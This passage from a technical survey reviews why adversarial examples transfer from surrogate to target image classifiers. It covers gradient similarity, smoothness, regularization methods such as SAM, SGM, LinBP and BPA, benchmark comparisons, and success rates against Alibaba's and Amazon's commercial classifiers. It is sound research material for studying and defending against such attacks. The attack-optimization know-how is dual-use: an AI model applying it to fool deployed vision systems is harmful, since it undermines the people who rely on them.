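Real networks' gradients are far from parallel. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023; not the team that developed TGR) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, an angle of about 82 degrees. A small step along the surrogate's gradient therefore raises the target's loss only a seventh as much as an equal step along the target's own. But two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of magnitude about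 0.02, and the slight alignment between surrogate and target was enough for PGD at 8/255 to fool VGG16 71.4% of the time.

### Complexity and gradient size

Demontis and colleagues derive two measures from this calculation, the size of the target's gradient and the cosine between that gradient and the surrogate's. They add a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss, defined as the variance of the loss at a given image across surrogates trained on different samples of data. If the loss changes a lot between training sets, the attack probably exploits details that the target doesn't share.

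They tested the measures on handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware, using linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. They trained each digit surrogate on 5,900 images that were not in the target's training data. Each model had a weakly and a strongly regularized version, and the two had similar accuracy. The strongly regularized versions had less variable losses and were better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. The cosine also correlated with the target's error under the transferred attack, relative to its error under a direct attack.

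The regularization result comes from an intervention, since only regularization differed within each pair. But the neural networks had just two hidden layers, with 50 units each in the digit experiments. On ResNets, Gubri and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, one of the regularizers in these tests, made transfer worse. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing complexity across different kinds of model.

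The same warning applies to gradient size, which in any case describes how vulnerable the target is. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients of the models tested, but it wasn't the easiest to fool.

### Where curvature breaks the calculation

The first-order formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same along the way. The next term of the expansion is

½ · r² · uᵀHu

where u is the direction of the step and H is the target's input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This term grows with the square of the distance, so the cosine at the original image matters less as the budget grows.

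The surrogate's curvature matters too, because an iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step. In the two-pixel network at (1, 0.55), the surrogate's gradient is (3, 1). Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1. After the attack moves about 0.32 in this direction, the first hidden unit switches on and the surrogate's gradient becomes (4, −1). The cosine falls to 0.84, and the attack starts moving the second pixel the wrong way for the target.

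Zhang and colleagues therefore study both similarity and input smoothness. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the surrogate's input Hessian, averaged over images, with lower values meaning a smoother surrogate. However, the class scores of a ReLU network are linear between switching points, so the Hessian does not capture the jumps in the gradient when units switch. In the two-pixel network, the eigenvalue is zero on both sides of the jump, although the gradient turns by 32 degrees there.

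### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability P that both networks classify the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. Write F for the surrogate and G for the target. The bound is

P ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α) + ε(1 − α)√(2 − 2S)] / (ε − c_G)

where

- α is the largest share of altered images that the surrogate still classifies correctly;
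- γ_F and γ_G are the two networks' error rates on unaltered images;
- ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation;
- S is the lowest cosine between the two gradients at any image;
- c_F is the smallest value, over all images, of (ℓ′ − ℓ − σε²/2)/‖ĝ‖₂, where ℓ′ is the surrogate's lowest loss for any wrong class at the altered image, ℓ is its loss for the correct class at the original image, and σ is its largest curvature at any image;
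- c_G is the largest value of the same expression for the target, with the curvature term added instead of subtracted.

A smoother surrogate has a smaller σ and therefore a larger c_F, which raises the bound. A higher S also raises it. The proof assumes that the loss has second derivatives along the whole path from the original image to the altered one. This assumption fails for a ReLU network whose units switch on or off along that path.

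The bound is also too weak to guarantee any transfer between real networks. If the attack ever fools the surrogate, c_F can't exceed ε. Zhang and colleagues argue that c_G is small. If it is about zero, the bound can be positive only when √(2 − 2S) is below 1, which requires a cosine above 0.5 at every image, but the measured average was 0.141. The theorem is a reason to measure smoothness and similarity, but the experiments have to show whether they predict transfer.

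### The trade-off in adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each version with three random seeds.

As the L2 budget for adversarial training increased, the surrogates became smoother, quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the similarity between their gradients and those of ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. This could explain why slight robustness helps transfer but strong robustness harms it. The first increases in the budget make the surrogate much smoother and reduce gradient similarity only a little, whereas later increases keep reducing similarity while adding almost no smoothness.

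They explain the first effect by arguing that adversarial training penalizes curvature. At a local minimum of the loss, the largest rise within a distance ε is about ½σε², which the training is meant to reduce. This estimate leaves out the gradient, which is zero at a minimum, but elsewhere adversarial training also penalizes the gradient's length.

For the second effect, they suggest that adversarial training moves the training data away from natural images, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target. They tested the idea indirectly, using four common ways of altering training data:

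- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix, in its usual form, mixes the labels as well as the images.
- Cutout hides a square of the image.
- Label smoothing gives some of the correct label's probability to the other classes.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with cutout and to below 0.05 with the other three methods, which all change labels. Transfer also fell, and at the strongest CutMix setting, success against VGG16 at 8/255 dropped from 71.4% to 15.7%. The label-changing methods did the most damage, which fits the earlier finding that CutMix helps only when a teacher network supplies the labels.

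Most of these changes also made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so they don't isolate the effect of similarity. Label smoothing, however, made the surrogates smoother, and attack success against VGG16 still fell to between 45% and 47%, evidently because the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness.

### Combining regularizers

Zhang and colleagues then looked for training methods that improve smoothness without altering the data. Two of them penalize derivatives with respect to the pixels. Input gradient regularization adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss, and Jacobian regularization adds the size of the derivatives of the class scores. Of the other two, explicit gradient regularization penalizes the loss gradient with respect to the weights, and SAM steers the weights toward flat regions of the loss.

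The table gives the average cosine with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and untargeted success rates against VGG16 in percent for PGD at 8/255.

| Surrogate training | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4 | 28.7 |
| Input gradient | 0.139 | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| Jacobian | 0.185 | 91.3 | 68.5 |
| Explicit gradient | 0.153 | 87.1 | 33.3 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1 | 58.7 |
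| SAM + input gradient | 0.153 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| SAM + Jacobian | 0.219 | 96.6 | 76.6 |

Input gradient regularization comes closest to changing smoothness alone, since the cosine stays almost the same. It raises success against VGG16 by 22 points on CIFAR-10, but with half the attack budget it lowers success against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 63.7%. These results are consistent with smoothness mainly helping attacks that move far from the original image.

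Smoothness alone doesn't correctly rank the methods by transfer. The two input regularizers gave much smoother surrogates than SAM, especially on CIFAR-10, but SAM usually transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. Combining SAM with either input regularizer gave the best results overall. The gains also appeared on commercial image classifiers. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, ImageNette examples fooled Alibaba Cloud's classifier 52.2% of the time when made with the ordinary surrogate and 93.4% when made with one trained using SAM and input gradient regularization. On Amazon's classifier, the rates were only 13.4% and 28.4%.

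Across the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between similarity and success against VGG16 fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. In linear regressions for each target and budget on both datasets, the two properties together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates. All the surrogates for a dataset had the same architecture, so these figures don't show that the two properties would predict transfer equally well across architectures.

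High similarity isn't sufficient for transfer either. When the target was a VGG16 trained with mixup, surrogates also trained with mixup had an average cosine similarity of 0.160 with it, compared with 0.038 for ordinary surrogates. Yet adversarial examples from the mixup surrogate fooled the target 54.4% of the time, while those from the ordinary one fooled it 69.3% of the time.

### Accuracy, depth and flat weights

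A surrogate's accuracy is the easiest property to measure, but it is one of the worst predictors of transfer. Its correlation with attack success in the same experiments ranged from −0.26 to 0.29. The ImageNette surrogate with the strongest label smoothing had the highest test accuracy, 98.0%, but its adversarial examples fooled VGG16 only 9.1% of the time with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

But all of these surrogates were accurate, so a weak correlation among them doesn't mean a poor classifier would work as a surrogate. Linearized networks and single ghost networks transferred worse when their accuracy dropped, at least in some attacks.

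Zhang and colleagues suspect that heavy data augmentation also limits vision transformers as surrogates. Adversarial examples made on a standard ViT-B/16 (84.5% accuracy) fooled DenseNet-121 on 37.6% of images, while those made on a version trained with SAM (80.2% accuracy) fooled it on 69.9%. The SAM version also lacked large-scale pretraining and strong augmentation, so any of the three differences could be responsible.

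The evidence on depth is weaker still. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, deeper ResNets did worse against VGG19 and about equally well against Inception-v3 without SGM. None of these studies varied depth while keeping smoothness and similarity fixed.

Both observation and intervention link weight-space flatness to transfer. Transfer peaked when sharpness dropped during ordinary training, and training with SAM, which deliberately reduces sharpness, improved transfer. But SAM also raised the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and VGG16's from 0.141 to 0.196, so flat weights may help by making the surrogate's gradient more typical of other networks. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a network trained with SAM behaves like an average of many networks. They found that flat weights made the surrogate only slightly smoother with respect to the pixels, and not reliably.

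The location of the flat region also seems to matter. Applying LGV to a surrogate trained with SAM lowered the success rate against VGG16 from 94.3% to 87.6% when the weights were collected with ordinary training. Collecting them with SAM instead raised it to 96.9%.

### Likeness between the architectures

Adversarial examples clearly transfer better when the surrogate and target belong to the same broad family of architectures. Testing this requires trying at least two surrogates on the same targets. In the PGD results of Wang, Mo and colleagues given earlier, ViT-B was by far the better surrogate against the transformer TNT-S, and Inception-v3 was by far the better one against Inception-v4.

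Among convolutional networks, the target's vulnerability can matter more than its similarity to the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial examples from the ordinary ResNet-18 surrogates fooled DenseNet-121 on 93.0% of images but the more similar ResNet-50 on only 79.9%.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports a more extreme case with handwritten digits. Examples made on a convolutional network fooled 100 copies of the same architecture 8% of the time on average, but fooled 100 random forests 74% of the time. Demontis and colleagues had seen that forests can be so fragile because their trees can depend on tiny differences. One tree separated eights from nines by whether a single pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.002.

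### Interactions between pixel changes

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* looks at the perturbation instead of the surrogate. It divides the perturbation into regions and writes v(S) for the rise in the surrogate's loss when the attacker perturbs only the regions in the set S. The interaction between regions a and b is the average, over sets S of other regions, of

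v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)

If changing one region raises the loss by 0.2, changing the other raises it by 0.1, and changing both raises it by 0.5, the interaction is 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2.

The paper's argument that large interactions harm transfer is partly about the incorrect classes. If the surrogate strongly favours one incorrect class, the attack pushes towards it, but the target may favour a different one. When the surrogate's predictions are more even, interactions are smaller and the attack is less specific. This argument assumes that networks usually differ in which incorrect class they favour most, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that they often make the same mistake.

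To prove results about particular methods, the paper keeps only the first two orders of the loss's Taylor expansion. The sum of all interactions, counting each region's interaction with itself, is then

δᵀHδ

where H is now the surrogate's input Hessian. This is twice the curvature term for the same perturbation. The interaction account is therefore closely related to the smoothness account, and the paper also proves that adversarially trained surrogates produce perturbations with smaller interactions.

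The paper proves that LinBP's total interaction is no larger than that of an ordinary perturbation of the same length. The proof covers two classes with cross-entropy loss, ignores the sign operation and assumes that activations barely change state.

In a ReLU network, these assumptions nearly guarantee the result. If no unit switches on or off, the difference between the two class scores is linear in the image, with some weight vector w. The Hessian is then a multiple of wwᵀ, and the ordinary attack moves exactly along w. No other perturbation of the same length has a larger total interaction, so the inequality would also hold if the ordinary attack were compared with random noise of that length.

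The result can also fail when a unit does switch. In the two-pixel network at (1, 0.55), the ordinary step of size 0.2 raises the loss by 0.7 through the first pixel alone, 0.2 through the second alone and 0.8 through both, so the interaction is −0.1. The LinBP step raises the loss by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so its interaction is +0.1. LinBP's interaction is larger even though the two perturbations have the same length.

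The paper explains ghost networks by analogy, without a proof. It treats dropout erosion as roughly similar to SGM, and skip connection erosion as roughly similar to adding noise to the network's output. It links skip connection erosion to an attack that adds noise to the image, and it has a single-step proof for that attack.

The experimental evidence is better than these proofs suggest. Besides the earlier correlation, the paper found that an attack transfers better when it directly penalizes interactions. This result comes from an intervention, but penalizing interactions also reduces curvature along the perturbation, so either change could explain the better transfer.

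### How much depends on the individual surrogate

Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two of them as surrogates to attack the other 100. For each surrogate, they perturbed each of 100 images in 100 different ways, using identical attack settings. They checked how often a matched pair of examples had the same outcome on a target.

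The two surrogates agreed 80% of the time on untargeted success and 82% on targeted success. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and without them the figures fell to 27% and 14%. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target.

The lower figures exaggerate the disagreement because they exclude many cases where both surrogates failed and none where the surrogates disagreed. The untargeted figures of 80% and 27% are consistent only if the excluded cases made up nearly three quarters of the total.

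Transfer also depends on the attack. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which follows the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the altered image very close to it, so a small difference in the target's boundary can undo the attack. Gradient attacks that use the whole perturbation budget usually push the image much further past the boundary, so their results probably depend less on the seed.

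Another measurement suggests that transfer is partly predictable. In a similar experiment with one surrogate, examples fooled 36% of the 100 targets on average, with a standard deviation of 45 points between examples. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 48 points, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. The standard deviation between perturbations of the same image was only 19 points on average, so much depended on the choice of image. An attacker could find promising images by testing examples on a few networks of their own, at least when those networks resemble the target.

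Seeds also affect average success rates. Across the three seeds that Zhang and colleagues used, ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates varied by about 3.5 points around their 71.4% average against VGG16. ImageNette surrogates with input gradient regularization varied by 14.3 points around 62.5%. Many comparisons of attacks use a single trained surrogate, so a difference of a few points between methods may not hold for the same network trained with another seed.

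### Predictors available without the target

An attacker can measure a surrogate's accuracy, depth, input smoothness and weight-space flatness directly, but must train several copies to measure the variability of its loss. Calculating AAI requires only the surrogate and some labelled images, and calculating interactions requires only the surrogate and the perturbation. Gradient similarity had the strongest correlation with success in most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but measuring it requires the target's gradient, as does measuring the size of that gradient. Similarity of architecture is useful only if the attacker knows roughly what the target is.

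Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating a surrogate's similarity to the target by comparing one's own surrogates with each other. They justify this with the triangle inequality, by which the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients is at most the sum of the angles each makes with a third network's gradient. At the cosines typical of different architectures, this bound is too loose to be useful. Two angles of 82 degrees add up to 164, so the surrogate's gradient could still point almost directly away from the target's.

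The approach still worked in practice. Within one architecture, SAM gave the highest similarity to other kinds of training, apart from comparisons involving adversarial training and the input regularizers. It also raised similarity to VGG16. An attacker who has a second network can measure how often the surrogate's examples fool that network, as Xu and colleagues did to choose a backward rule. This measurement reflects smoothness, similarity and everything else that affects transfer to the second network, but the real target may respond differently.

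## How the methods compare under the same settings

The success rates in the papers that proposed these methods can't be used to rank them. Wu and colleagues compared their SGM results with earlier ones, but the papers differed in dataset, number of images, image size, perturbation budget, number of steps and step size. Four studies tested several of the methods side by side. Their rankings differ, but most of the differences have traceable causes.

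### SGM, LinBP, ghost networks and BPA on ResNet-50

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* contains the earliest of these comparisons. With 300 steps of I-FGSM and a budget of 0.05, the average success rate over five convolutional targets was 38.6% for the unmodified ResNet-50, 52.1% with SGM, 75.5% with LinBP and 78.9% with both. Guo and colleagues tried nine values of γ for SGM and reported the best, so poor tuning of SGM can't explain LinBP's lead. With single-step FGSM, SGM lowered the average from 36.1% to 33.1%, while LinBP raised it slightly.

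Wang, Tong and He added ghost networks and their own method, BPA, to the comparison, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also varied the base attack. VMI-FGSM, the strongest in the table, is a momentum attack that corrects each gradient using the gradients at 20 random nearby images. The averages cover six ordinary target models and three trained with ensemble adversarial training. All figures are success rates in percent.

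| Change to ResNet-50 | PGD → DenseNet | PGD, average | MI-FGSM, average | VMI-FGSM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 41.2 |
| Ghost networks | 42.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 | 45.9 |
| SGM | 51.7 | 26.3 | 34.8 | 48.5 |
| LinBP | 59.3 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| BPA | 70.7 | 37.1 | 47.0 | 53.5 |

BPA comes first in every column, but its lead over the next method shrinks from 7.8 points with PGD to 5.1 with VMI-FGSM. LinBP drops from second place to fourth and does slightly worse than the unmodified surrogate against two of the three defended networks. Ghost networks gain more with VMI-FGSM than with PGD, perhaps because VMI-FGSM computes extra gradients at each step and so averages over more random variants of the surrogate.

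With PGD at the larger budget of 16/255, the methods rank in the same order, but LinBP's lead over SGM grows from 3 points to 8.

SGM was probably at a disadvantage in these tests. Wang, Tong and He set its γ to 0.5, well above the value near 0.2 that worked best for ResNet-50 in other experiments, but they tuned BPA's pooling temperature and starting layer on the same nine targets.

In targeted attacks with 300 steps of PGD at 8/255, the methods ranked in the same order against DenseNet, with success rates of 4.5% for the unmodified surrogate, 10.2% with ghost networks, 15.1% with SGM, 16.1% with LinBP and 23.8% with BPA. Replacing PGD with MI-FGSM cut SGM's rate to 5.8% but left BPA's almost unchanged at 23.3%. Against SENet, SGM had a higher rate than LinBP with PGD, 9.8% compared with 7.9%. No method exceeded 3% against any of the defended networks.

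### The 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more methods and more kinds of target. It uses 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and, for most methods, ten steps of MI-FGSM. The defended targets are an adversarially trained network, a classifier protected by randomized smoothing (which takes a vote over predictions for noisy copies of the image), and three systems that try to clean the image before classifying it.

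*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021), or LLTA, is a method in the benchmark closely related to SGM. It learns separate decay factors for the skip connections during the attack and also randomly resizes and pads the image.

The next table gives average success rates in percent. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which is left out here.

| Method | 3 convolutional | 4 transformer | 5 defended | All 12 |
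|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM only | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Ghost networks | 66.5 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| SGM | 64.9 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| LinBP | 72.1 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 42.1 |
| IAA | 70.5 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 43.7 |
| LGV | 91.2 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Dark surrogate | 88.1 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 56.3 |
| Model alignment | 90.6 | 59.2 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| BPA | 92.1 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| LLTA | 91.8 | 62.7 | 54.4 | 66.5 |
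| Bayesian surrogate | 98.6 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 71.9 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 |

SGM and LinBP have the same overall average, but LinBP does better on convolutional targets and SGM on transformers and defences. BPA needs no training, yet it matches model alignment and beats both LGV and the dark surrogate. IAA is less than 2 points ahead of SGM here, although it had a large lead in the path-search comparison with a ResNet-152 surrogate.

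Wang and colleagues list the ghost network attack among attacks on four networks at once, including VGG-16, but it almost certainly used ResNet-50 alone. It fools VGG-16 only 77.4% of the time, compared with 100% for a plain attack on all four. Its low rank among the ensemble attacks therefore doesn't show how it compares with them. The 9.9% reported against the Swin transformer also looks like a misprint. Swin and Visformer are the two transformers most vulnerable to an attack with momentum alone, so the ghost attack's rates against them would normally be close, and its rate against Visformer is 41.5%. If the true value for Swin is 39.9%, the attack's average against the transformers is 32.2%, close to SGM's.

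Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that success on ordinary models carries over to defended ones, and how much it does depends heavily on the defence. BPA raises the success rate against HGD, one of the image-cleaning systems, from 17.9% to 76.3%, but against the adversarially trained network only from 40.6% to 43.9%. Even the Bayesian surrogate reaches just 48.6% against that network, and only DRA does much better, at 70.8%.

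### A stronger base attack

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, suspected that some methods look good only because researchers add them to weak attacks. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, therefore runs each method on two base attacks. One is I-FGSM. The other combines a form of momentum with random resizing, shifting, adding noise and randomly removing patches of the perturbation. Both attacks take 100 steps and compute one gradient per step.

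They tuned every method on 500 separate images and one set of target models, then tested it on 15 others, seven convolutional networks and eight transformers. The table shows error rates in percent, calculated from their reported accuracies, for ResNet-50 surrogates at 8/255. RFA is the surrogate with slight adversarial training. The last column covers three adversarially trained targets.

| Method | I-FGSM, 15 new targets | Strong attack, 15 new targets | Strong attack, 3 robust targets |
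|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified surrogate | 10.1 | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| LinBP | 21.2 | 47.0 | 5.8 |
| LGV | 21.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| SGM | 23.1 | 50.1 | 6.2 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 31.8 | 52.9 | 7.0 |
| DRA | 34.2 | 31.2 | 11.7 |
| RFA | 36.1 | 37.9 | 13.6 |

The stronger base attack adds 37 points without any change to the surrogate, more than any surrogate change adds to I-FGSM. With this stronger attack, SGM adds only 2.5 points and the Bayesian surrogate only 5.3, while LinBP adds nothing. RFA and DRA, the two best methods with I-FGSM, make the stronger attack much worse on ordinary targets but remain the best against adversarially trained ones.

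SGM beats LinBP here even with I-FGSM, the reverse of the result in the LinBP paper. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and LinBP also leads on those in the 2026 benchmark. In TA-Bench, however, more than half of the new targets are transformers.

DRA's results look even harder to reconcile, since it is far ahead in the 2026 benchmark and last in TA-Bench with the strong attack. But the benchmark uses a budget of 16/255, and Li and colleagues tested that budget too, on the nine models other than the surrogate in their first set:

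| ResNet-50 surrogate, strong attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.3 | 84.7 |
| DRA | 48.9 | 85.3 |
| RFA | 57.0 | 90.3 |

Doubling the perturbation budget removes DRA's disadvantage and turns RFA's disadvantage into an advantage. This fits the earlier evidence that smooth surrogates help most when the attack can change the image a lot. The weaker base attack in the 2026 benchmark explains much of the remaining difference, because it leaves more room for improvement.

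Because of the picture damage possible at 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues supplement the usual test at that budget with stricter ones.

Results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are also unrepresentative of how SGM and LinBP perform with other surrogates. With the strong attack on the 15 new targets, SGM raises the error rate from 51.3% to 68.1% when the surrogate is the transformer Swin-B. LinBP can help or hurt, depending on the surrogate. It raises the error rate from 57.5% to 69.2% with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, but lowers it from 44.5% to 6.1% with EfficientNetV2-M, another convolutional network.

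### Smaller choices that change the order

Including the surrogate in an average favors methods that fit it closely. The Meta-Transfer Attack trains a new surrogate so that its adversarial examples raise the loss of existing networks. In the 2026 benchmark, it fools the original surrogate, ResNet-50, only 68.7% of the time, while IAA fools it every time. IAA has the higher average success rate when ResNet-50 is included (48.1% to 47.0%), but the Meta-Transfer Attack has the higher average when ResNet-50 is excluded (45.2% to 43.7%). *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* avoids this problem by leaving out attacks on the surrogate, and it tunes its settings on 1,000 images outside the test set.

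The choice of test images matters most for weak attacks and defended targets. The LinBP and BPA papers use only images that all their ordinary targets classify correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, plain I-FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% against the adversarially trained network but only 7.5% against ViT. Most of the 39.7% is probably mistakes that the defended network makes without an attack, and counting these as successes makes the differences between methods look smaller.

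Many image classifiers resize and crop a picture before processing it, which can disturb an adversarial perturbation. Li and colleagues found that some papers skip this step. In their test with I-FGSM on ResNet-50, restoring each target's normal preprocessing lowered the error rate from 13.8% to 12.2%. This 1.6-point drop is small, but it is larger than some published differences between methods.

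Wang and colleagues add that many studies test images stored as floating-point numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save a PNG or JPEG file. Saving rounds every pixel value to a whole number, and JPEG compression changes the perturbation further.

They also recommend using the new ResNet weights from the widely used torchvision library, which were trained with stronger data augmentation. This is a substantial change for surrogates, because some kinds of augmentation sharply reduced transfer in the experiments on gradient similarity. Two papers that both attack from "ResNet-50" may therefore have surrogates of very different quality.

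### Which combinations add up

Wang, Tong and He tested BPA together with each of the other three methods. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over their nine target models for adversarial examples made with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Added method | Without BPA | With BPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 47.0 |
| SGM | 34.8 | 53.5 |
| LinBP | 35.8 | 50.0 |
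| Ghost networks | 29.8 | 48.5 |

The gains from SGM and BPA are almost independent, since SGM turns 11% of the failures into successes without BPA and 12% with it. In the formula for a residual block, SGM changes the weight of the whole module, while BPA changes the derivatives inside it and in the pooling layer, so the two changes don't overlap.

LinBP alone turns 12% of failed attacks into successes, but when added to BPA it does so for only 6% of the remaining failures. Both methods replace the derivative of the same ReLUs, and a layer can have only one backward rule. On ResNet-50, the combination may still benefit from LinBP's rescaling of the residual modules. On VGG-19, which has no residual modules, adding LinBP to BPA lowered PGD's success rate against DenseNet from 48.0% to 40.9%.

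The gains from SGM and LinBP partly overlap. At a budget of 0.05, adding SGM turns 22% of I-FGSM's failures into successes, but only 14% of LinBP's. Guo and colleagues got a larger gain by combining LinBP with a feature-level attack, which pushes one hidden layer further in the direction of an existing perturbation. This raised LinBP's average success rate from 75.5% to 83.6%, and adding SGM as well raised it only to 84.7%.

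Trained surrogates differ in how much they gain from a new backward rule. In the earlier tests, SGM added little to the SAM surrogate, LinBP added little to the Bayesian one, and ghost networks did not help LGV. These surrogates already make the attack depend less on one exact set of weights, and the added methods probably work largely in the same way. SGM adds more to a surrogate with slight adversarial training, as the RFA results of Wang, Mo and colleagues showed.

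### Gradient computations and training

A ten-step attack normally computes ten gradients, and using SGM, LinBP, BPA or a new ghost network at each step doesn't change that number. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, or 210 in total. In the BPA experiments, MI-FGSM with BPA used ten gradients and succeeded 47.0% of the time, while VMI-FGSM on the unmodified surrogate used 210 and succeeded 41.2% of the time.

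The variance tuning in VMI-FGSM may be unnecessary. In TA-Bench, a simple attack that averaged the same number of gradients over noisy copies of the image did better. Li and colleagues recommend comparing any method that computes several gradients per step with a baseline like this one that computes the same number. The same comparison would be right for ghost networks averaged within a step and for Bayesian surrogates with several draws.

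Fine-tuning a surrogate also takes computation, but the attacker does it only once. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so fine-tuning the Bayesian surrogate for ten epochs with two gradients per update takes about 26 million single-image gradient computations. VMI-FGSM computes 200 more gradients per attacked image than MI-FGSM, so its extra computation reaches the same total after about 128,000 images. LGV uses ten epochs with one gradient per update, which VMI-FGSM's extra computation matches after about 64,000 images.

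An experiment on 5,000 images is far below either number, so fine-tuning takes far more compute than any other option at that size. A backward rule such as BPA's adds almost no compute at any scale. Downloading weights that someone else has fine-tuned avoids the training but limits the attacker to the architectures and training settings that others have released.
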